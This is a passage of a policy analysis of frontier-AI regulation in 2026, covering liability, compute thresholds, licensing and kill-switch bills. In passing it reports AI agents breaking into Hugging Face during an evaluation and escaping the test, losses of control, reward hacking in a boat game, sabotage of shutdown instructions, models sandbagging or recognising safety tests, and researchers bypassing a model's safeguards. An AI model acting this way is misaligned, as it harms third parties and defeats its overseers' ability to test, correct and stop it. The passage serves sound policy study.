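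This result is of limited use to a regulator of frontier AI because it assumes a trial that reveals the harm exactly, which is the test regulators lack. The 2026 version is much closer to a regulator's position today. Its trial leaves some uncertainty, and liability up to the developer's revenue no longer produces the right decision, even after the trial.

The newer version also allows developers to be more optimistic than the rest of society. Even unlimited liability then fails, because a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong doesn't expect to pay damages. A tax in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, could work if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but if asked, developers would pretend to be pessimists to get a lower tax. Guerreiro and colleagues' main recommendation is therefore compulsory trials followed by approval, which they had found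 insufficient in 2023 because developers would still design products that were too risky. The two findings are compatible because the 2026 model assumes that the developer has already designed the product.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) considers a regulator that lacks good information about individual firms, and firms that may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. Under these conditions, neither liability nor regulation is always better, and using both generally works better than using one. A safety rule sets a minimum for all firms, including those with no assets to lose. Liability then leads the more dangerous firms to exceed that minimum, provided they can pay damages.

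In 1990 the economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason to use both liability and safety rules. Firms that don't know what standard of care a court will apply may take too little care, and a safety rule can correct this. The economists found that the rule should then require less than it would if it were used alone. By the same logic, a government with partly effective liability can use a milder stand-in rule than a government with no liability.

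Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect the incentive problem to grow. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power does, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Firms then profit from deploying AI whose work nobody has checked, while the public shares the risk. Using AI to check the work can create false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots. The economists want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of extreme losses. In the judgment-proof example, if the precautions were human checking and their cost doubled to $0.6 billion, they would still be worthwhile for society, but a firm would take them only if it had more than $60 billion in assets.

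### What California and the Senate are trying

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

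The suit rests on California's unfair competition law and on *public nuisance*, a legal doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from its risky practices. The complaint's title doesn't mention damages. A win would therefore work more like a court-written safety rule for one company than like a price on harm.

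The payments he seeks wouldn't track the harm closely either. The unfair competition law has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, though a court that counted every misled customer could reach a far larger sum. Giving up profits leaves a company no worse off than if it had never taken the risk, however large the risk was to others.

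Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These look very much like Weil's near misses, in which a small harm reveals a developer's weak control over its models. But the nonprofits are asking only for a court order, so their case won't establish how much a developer should pay for a near miss.

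Cases about everyday harm come closer to setting a price. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking damages from OpenAI on grounds that include negligence and strict liability. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users when California filed its case. These cases could show how courts decide whether a model caused an injury and what care its developer owed. But OpenAI can afford to pay for injuries of this size, so a verdict would not address the judgment-proof problem.

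Congress may change the rules before the courts have settled them. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a *duty of care* for developers of the most advanced models and let the government block releases. Stan writes that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, 2026). Victims who sue for negligence normally have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, so the bill could remove one obstacle to their suits. The negotiators had not published the text, and the reported terms don't specify whether victims could sue or only the government could. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, that might affect suits like California's, which use older and more general laws.

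### What a court victory would leave uncovered

For harms that a developer can afford to pay for, liability already exists but is mostly untested. Judges have the doctrines they need, and a few years of verdicts could show developers what to expect. A rule that substitutes for liability for these harms should have an early review date, because liability may soon prove good enough.

If a firm worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in harm, no court can make it pay the remaining $90 billion. Legislators could cover part of that gap by requiring insurance or allowing much larger punitive damages. The obstacle to doing so is mainly political, though insurers would also struggle to set a premium.

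Liability after the event can never cover a catastrophe that no firm, insurer or government could pay for, or that left no working courts. Developers would have to pay in advance, through near-miss damages or a tax on risk, and setting the amount would require an estimate of the catastrophe's probability. A regulator that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can't make that estimate with any confidence, so pricing the largest harms depends on developing a test for dangerous models.

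## Compute thresholds

Legislators who have neither a reliable safety test nor a price on catastrophe have mostly written their rules around training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts from just two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

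Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times that threshold but well below the 10^26 in American laws. Meta released models of both sizes in 2024.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need just 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens.

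Someone who doesn't know these numbers can estimate compute from the number of chips, but has to guess how heavily they were used. The earlier figure of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for ten thousand A100s assumed the chips ran at their rated speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the rated speed, the total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

The law also has to specify which operations count. The EU counts everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage. In 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

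### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110 set the first American compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in October 2023. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that no model on the market had reached that level at the time, and sees no strong technical basis for the number. State legislators kept it anyway, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the duties that followed.

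| Rule | Compute line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Notify the government, share test results, report how the model is protected from theft | Revoked in January 2025 |
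| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and more than $100 million of compute | Keep a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, report incidents within 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, with the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since January 2026 |
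| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The thresholds barely changed in 2026, but the powers to enforce them did. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In March, New York replaced its definition of a large developer, which depended on compute costs, with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The state opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

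Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that uses California's threshold. It takes effect in 2027 and, unlike the laws in California and New York, requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. Maldonado notes that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives uses the same 10^26 threshold.

### Selecting models and forbidding them

Under these rules, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to test, report or publish something, but no model is forbidden because of its size. The Commission's power to restrict access depends on more than the compute figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes a threshold that triggers a pause. It argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can't find failures that nobody has thought of, so officials should use them only to help set the threshold, not to decide whether training stops.

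Mistakenly restricting a safe model does far more damage when the rule is a ban than when it is a lighter requirement. To pass the break-even test, a ban therefore needs a larger share of the models above its threshold to be dangerous, unless it also prevents much more harm.

As a middle option, Heim and Koessler accept that a government could attach precautionary safeguards to the compute threshold, as long as developers can drop them once evidence shows they aren't needed.

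### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds partly because compute can be estimated before a model is built. Most other measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users, exist only after the developer has built or released it. By then the developer has spent the money, and someone could steal the model.

Compute is also hard to fake. A model may learn to recognise a safety test and behave well during it, but it can't change the number of operations used to train it. A developer could lie about the figure, though Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret training run when it would probably be caught. That is plausible for a firm that rents its chips, but a company with its own data centres has no cloud provider to confirm the figure.

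The other argument for compute thresholds is that compute predicts capability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular relationships in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic. Scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who knew the next model's training compute could have predicted its average error fairly well, but probably not the jump in arithmetic.

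### How strong the correlation is now

Training compute correlates strongly with capability across the whole range of models. A modern model trained with 10^26 FLOP will almost certainly be more capable than one trained with 10^22. But among models near a threshold, a difference in training method can easily outweigh a difference in compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and then improved this way would match an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^25, but the EU would presume that only the second was risky.

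Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists small models that outperform larger ones. Some of its examples are weak evidence against compute thresholds because they compare parameters, not compute. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, using about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's much smaller Llama-3 8B used nearly twice as much compute because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Falcon 180B is a better comparison, since it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama-3 8B, released only seven months later, outperformed it with about a fifth of the compute.

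More recent evidence is hard to get. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP, all released in 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, although its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider government review before release.

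Three seems suspiciously low, given that Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023 would have reached about 6 × 10^26 by mid-2026. One possible explanation is that outsiders can no longer estimate the compute behind the leading models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that companies don't always disclose the exact figure or even keep track of it. Another is that developers may have put more of their compute into stages other than pretraining. A reporting duty would solve the first problem, but the second would mean that compute had become a weaker proxy. Without the companies' own figures, nobody can say how well compute separates today's best models from the rest.

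Even if compute perfectly predicted how capable a model is, it would not perfectly predict how dangerous it is, because compute does not measure the developer's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's compute threshold, yet US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four ways the proxy decays

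*The role of compute thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is slower than any of the rates Barnett collected, but it still amounts to a factor of 16 in three years. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP of training compute in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the EU's threshold.

Hardware also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and the price of compute halves every two years, the same run costs $25 million four years later. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year while covering a growing number of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold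 covers even more harmless models, and raising it misses even more dangerous ones.

In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, and the small model gains much of the stronger one's ability. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Writing the answers takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, because generating text needs only two operations per parameter for each token. Training the small model takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if the regulator counts both steps.

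Legislators could count a stronger model's training compute toward any model distilled from it, but then every model distilled from a large one would exceed the threshold, including one that only sorts customer emails. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped this provision because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models that a distillation rule would miss.

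A user can get more out of a model by spending more compute at the time of use, either letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300. Repeated attempts only help if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy in hacking because a break-in either works or fails. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts and reason for longer. None of the threshold regimes the paper examined attaches any duty to compute at the time of use.

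*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a measure that adds the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, each with its own weight. If the weights were equal, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would offset a hundredfold cut in training compute. However, users decide after release how much inference compute to use. A regulator could ask developers for the maximum they let customers use on one task, but nobody can enforce that limit once people can download the model.

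In reinforcement learning after pretraining, a model attempts many tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens the behavior that led to success. Heim and Koessler left out such later stages because they used little compute, but developers can now use much more compute on them. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the model is below the EU's threshold when only pretraining is counted but above it when both stages are.

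This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because the law can count compute from all stages. The EU does this, and SB 53 also includes reinforcement learning. But Heim and Koessler object that the scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pretraining. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more or less ability than a FLOP of pretraining, two models with the same total compute may differ widely in ability.

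### Critics and defenders

Cohere, an AI developer, based its paper on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of its research lab. The paper contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds that doctors use, where good evidence links birth weight directly to harm. For AI, the regulator has to assume both that compute produces capability and that capability produces risk. Hooker disputes the second assumption, arguing that risk depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model.

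van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, has a real case. The Dutch tax agency used a simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud, based on facts such as income and dual nationality. It wrongly flagged many people, and the results included unjust debt collection, broken families and suicides. No plausible compute threshold would have covered that system.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this point. Transformer says that compute is a poor guide to racial bias or sexual deepfakes and that governments need other rules for them. Its argument for thresholds concerns abilities that no model has yet but the next ones might, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. These are likely to appear first in the largest models. The Dutch case is therefore a good argument against making compute the centre of all AI law, but a weak one against using compute to look for new catastrophic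 risks.

Dean Ball objects in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives developers another reason to cut compute, a cost they already want to reduce. American banking law also imposes extra duties on large banks, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute to escape the rules usually ends up with a less capable and less risky model. That holds while the algorithms stay the same, but a developer who finds a better algorithm can escape the rules without making its model less capable.

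How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If a training run costs $100 million, the developer can already save $10 million by cutting compute by a tenth, and avoiding some paperwork adds little to that incentive. A threshold that triggered a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to find ways to stay below it.

Ball also describes a dilemma. If regulators keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the rule applies only to the biggest companies, which already test their models, and smaller developers soon reach the same abilities without any oversight. If regulators leave the threshold alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would stop using thresholds to trigger regulation of models but would accept reporting duties for the largest training runs. This leaves him closer to Heim and Koessler than his title suggests. They want notification too,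 and differ from Ball mainly over whether crossing the threshold should also require tests.

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the problem with compute thresholds goes beyond which number is chosen. The EU first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, then added a compute threshold when general-purpose models arrived. Developers then began to rely more on compute at the time of use. Leicht expects such shifts to continue, so he favours transparency rules that don't depend on how developers build their models. He is just as doubtful about rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability. He thinks they would be either too vague to follow or so specific that developers could manipulate the result, for example by making a model underperform on a test. This makes capability tests a less obvious replacement for compute thresholds.

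The strongest reply to the critics is a practical one from Transformer, which argues that without a threshold the government would have to test every model, at a cost only large companies could bear. The example with 200 models gives a rough idea of when this is right. A test that wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless models gained about 16 units on the 160 models below the threshold, or about 0.1 units per model. Testing those 160 models is therefore worthwhile only if each test costs less than that, which is a tenth of the benefit from a typical harmless model. A full set of tests for biological and hacking risks could easily cost more than a tenth of the benefit from a start-up's modest chatbot.

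This argument depends on the threshold continuing to separate small developers from large ones. If Epoch AI's projection is right, a threshold of 10^26 will do that quite badly by 2030.

### When wording drifts from purpose

*The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, describes how such rules fail when the proxy they rely on stops serving the law's purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research, where a system may maximise the score its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. OpenAI once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The AI stopped racing and drove in circles to collect bonuses.

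In 1992 the US Congress passed a law requiring makers of home digital recorders to pay royalties on the equipment. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape, and the law's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. The law had become obsolete within six years, and a court later ruled that it didn't cover an early MP3 player because the player copied music from a hard drive.

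American export controls on supercomputers are a closer parallel to compute thresholds. In 1991 the government set the threshold at 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so officials raised it repeatedly, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link many unrestricted computers and outperform most supercomputers. Officials could adjust the threshold as individual computers got faster, but no adjustment could address clusters. The government kept using the same measure until 2006.

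AI compute thresholds face two kinds of problem. A regulator can respond to growing training runs by changing the number, but distillation and heavy use of compute after release require a different measure. LawAI recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in the law, review the rule regularly and let an agency change it quickly. In its advice to California, it also recommends exemptions and several tiers of duties, and suggests capability tests to complement compute.

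EU law provides for most of this. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and CSIS notes that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*), and some researchers have recommended 10^26. But as of April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to any change, even though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, calls it outdated). California's arrangement is weaker because a state department will report each year from 2027 on whether the definition still works, but can't change it.

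The choice of a new threshold also depends on which danger it is meant to address. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models because nobody knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the aim is to watch any model that could help someone build a weapon, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because such a model is just as dangerous after a rival releases a better one, unless society has improved its defences in the meantime. The EU's instruction to reflect the state of the art fits the first aim better. Governor Gavin Newsom had the second in mind when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

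### Regulating developers instead of models

A law can also apply to companies above a certain size and cover everything they build. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this kind of approach in 2025. A company's size is easier to observe than the compute behind each of its models, and few companies would shrink to avoid a reporting duty. The law would also apply whether a model's abilities came from pretraining, distillation or reinforcement learning.

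California and New York reserve the heaviest duties for developers that pass a $500 million revenue test and have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A large company whose models all stay below that compute threshold avoids those duties, as does a small company with a model far above it. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead use spending, covering models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the past year. CSIS thinks this could cover cheap but powerful models such as DeepSeek-R1, because the yearly total includes the experiments that led to the final training run. The bill would still not cover a small firm that distilled another company's model.

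Revenue is a particularly poor measure for a young company. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. If it spends most of that money on training, it may have too little left to pay damages for harm it causes, and the revenue test also exempts it from the strictest safety duties. A test based on spending would cover it.

A rule that applies to the whole company is less precise, because it also covers a large developer's harmless models. This hardly matters when the rule requires the company to publish a safety framework, since it can write one framework for all its models. It would matter a great deal if the rule stopped or delayed releases, because every minor product would be held up along with the dangerous ones.

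## Licences and the power to block a release

A compute threshold can also determine who needs permission. Under a licensing law, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can't release it, or in stricter versions can't train it, until an official agrees. The law has to specify who must apply, what applicants have to show, who decides, how sure the decision-maker must be, and what happens by default when the evidence is inconclusive. Without a reliable safety test, the evidence could be inconclusive in most cases, so the default would largely determine whether developers can proceed.

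In the 200-model example, 8 of the 40 large models are dangerous. The weak test, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, flags 16 of the 40 on average, and 40% of those are dangerous. Of the 24 that pass, 6.7% are dangerous.

| Rule for refusing a licence | Models refused | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unless the developer shows that the chance of danger is below the break-even share of 4.8% | 40 | 128 |
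| Refuse only if the agency shows that the model is more likely dangerous than not | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse if the test flags the model | 16 | 118 |

The effect of a licence depends on who has the burden of proof, even when the models and the test are the same. If developers have to prove that a model is safe, none of them can, because even a model that passes the test is too likely to be dangerous. The licence then amounts to a ban on large models. If the agency has to prove that a model is dangerous, it can't do that either, and the licence is a formality.

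Refusing only the flagged models achieves more than 90% of the gain from refusing all of them, and lets about 22 harmless models reach the public. But a regulator can choose this rule only if it knows roughly how often the test is wrong. Without a test, every large model has the same 20% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator has to refuse all or none.

### What aircraft and drug regulators can measure

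Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to regulate AI the way they regulate aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

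Aircraft and drug regulators block the sale of a new airliner or medicine until its maker has shown that it meets the standard. This doesn't amount to a ban, because the maker of a good product can pass. An airliner's wing, for example, has to hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers understand those loads well, and a wing bends the same way on a test rig as in the air.

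American drug regulators have traditionally asked for two successful trials. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective, the chance that both do is 1 in 1,600. Trials are worse at finding rare harms, but the regulator can still estimate how common an undetected harm might be. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true frequency is probably below 1 in 1,000.

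Approval can be slow even with good tests. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process. An AI regulator that copied the default of blocking release, but not the tests, would also be slow, and a safe model would have no way to pass.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Licensing became a prominent idea in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and others, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and listed licensing as one possible way to enforce the standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. A licence would require steps such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. Neither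 proposal set a pass mark, and Congress did not enact the framework.

The two senators now have a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Two House bills followed in July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are promoting the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran are promoting the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senate leaders have also been negotiating their duty-of-care bill, which includes a power to block releases. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies could challenge a block in federal court.

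In June, OpenAI released a blueprint, and eight days later Anthropic (2026) released a detailed framework alongside Amodei's essay. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's blueprint.

| Proposal | Trigger | Test | If the evidence is inconclusive | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department testing, with no pass mark | Release goes ahead | None for testing a model; programme ends after seven years | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
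| Senate draft | "Most advanced" models, not yet defined | Undecided | Probably release, since the government must act to block | Undecided | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Release, after a halt of up to 45 days | Final orders last 90 days, renewable | House bill, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of compute and $500 million of yearly revenue from the technology | A serious incident has happened | Model stays in use | Five days to answer an appeal | House bill, not law |
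| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million of yearly AI revenue or $1 billion of yearly research spending | Outside evaluation of four risks | Release goes ahead | Outside evaluation begins within six months of enactment | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Undefined | Government evaluation before release | Release goes ahead | Developer may release once the evaluator's time runs out | Company proposal |

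Several of these proposals include a power to block a release, but none requires a developer to prove that its model is safe. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill looks most like a licence, because it would forbid anyone to release a large model without joining the Energy Department's testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could still release its model, however badly it scored in the tests.

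The bill's main benefit would be information. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, based on what it had learned. Helping researchers build a reliable test would justify the formality.

Amodei's essay suggests a stricter default than his company's framework. The framework's main option for blocking models would let an agency block one if the developer skipped its reports or its outside evaluation, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access. The agency could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. An optional safeguard would forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

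METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much this wording matters. METR judged the risk low but found the company's report inadequate. An aircraft maker with a review like that would have to produce better evidence. Under Anthropic's framework, the review would probably not count as a violation, because it didn't find a significant risk.

OpenAI's blueprint assigns testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that could not block a release. Khan points out that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing, since a developer could release a model if the tests ran late. Methods for measuring loss of control don't exist yet, and CAISI would develop them with the companies whose models it tests.

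The Senate draft could turn out stricter. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The reported terms leave open whether the secretary could block a model for lack of proof. If so, the burden of proof would shift to the developer.

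The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. By late September the talks had stalled, and Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said it could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Cantwell published her own principles, which again included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

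### Emergency orders

A government that can't judge a model in advance may still be able to stop it after something goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. Disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day. An appeal would not suspend the order, and would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days.

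This avoids the need for a safety test, but it only works if the first incident is survivable and the developer still controls the model. Nobody can shut down copies of weights that people have already downloaded. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the company could argue that the exclusion covers the best-known incident of the summer. The government might reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents got out.

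The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model before any incident had occurred. The model would have to present an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement, with no technical assessment, and would lapse within 45 days. To extend the halt, the secretary would have to make a full written finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would also have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

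This arrangement reverses the default for a short time, which makes sense if investigators can learn something in those weeks. Suppose the benefit of 1 from a harmless model in the 200-model example comes from a year of use. A 45-day halt then forfeits about 0.12 of that benefit. If the halt always revealed whether a model was dangerous, it would be worthwhile for any model with more than a 0.6% chance of being so. If the investigators learn nothing, the secretary still has inconclusive evidence and has to allow the release.

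The US government has already blocked a model without any of these laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The danger came from what the model could do for any user, so nationality was a poor proxy for it.

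### An accord without a power to block

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

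The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds the evidence inconclusive, the company decides whether to release the model, and no official can overrule it.

This could still make models safer, because a board that receives a bad audit may delay a release to protect the company. But the board has the least reason to delay when the harm would fall mainly on strangers. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), the groups asked for compulsory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

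### Established firms and captured regulators

Critics of licensing often suspect the motives of large companies that ask for it. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Whatever Anthropic's motives, licensing can put small companies at a disadvantage. A $20 million application would cost 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Delay adds to the disadvantage, because an established company can sell its older models while it waits and a start-up may have nothing to sell.

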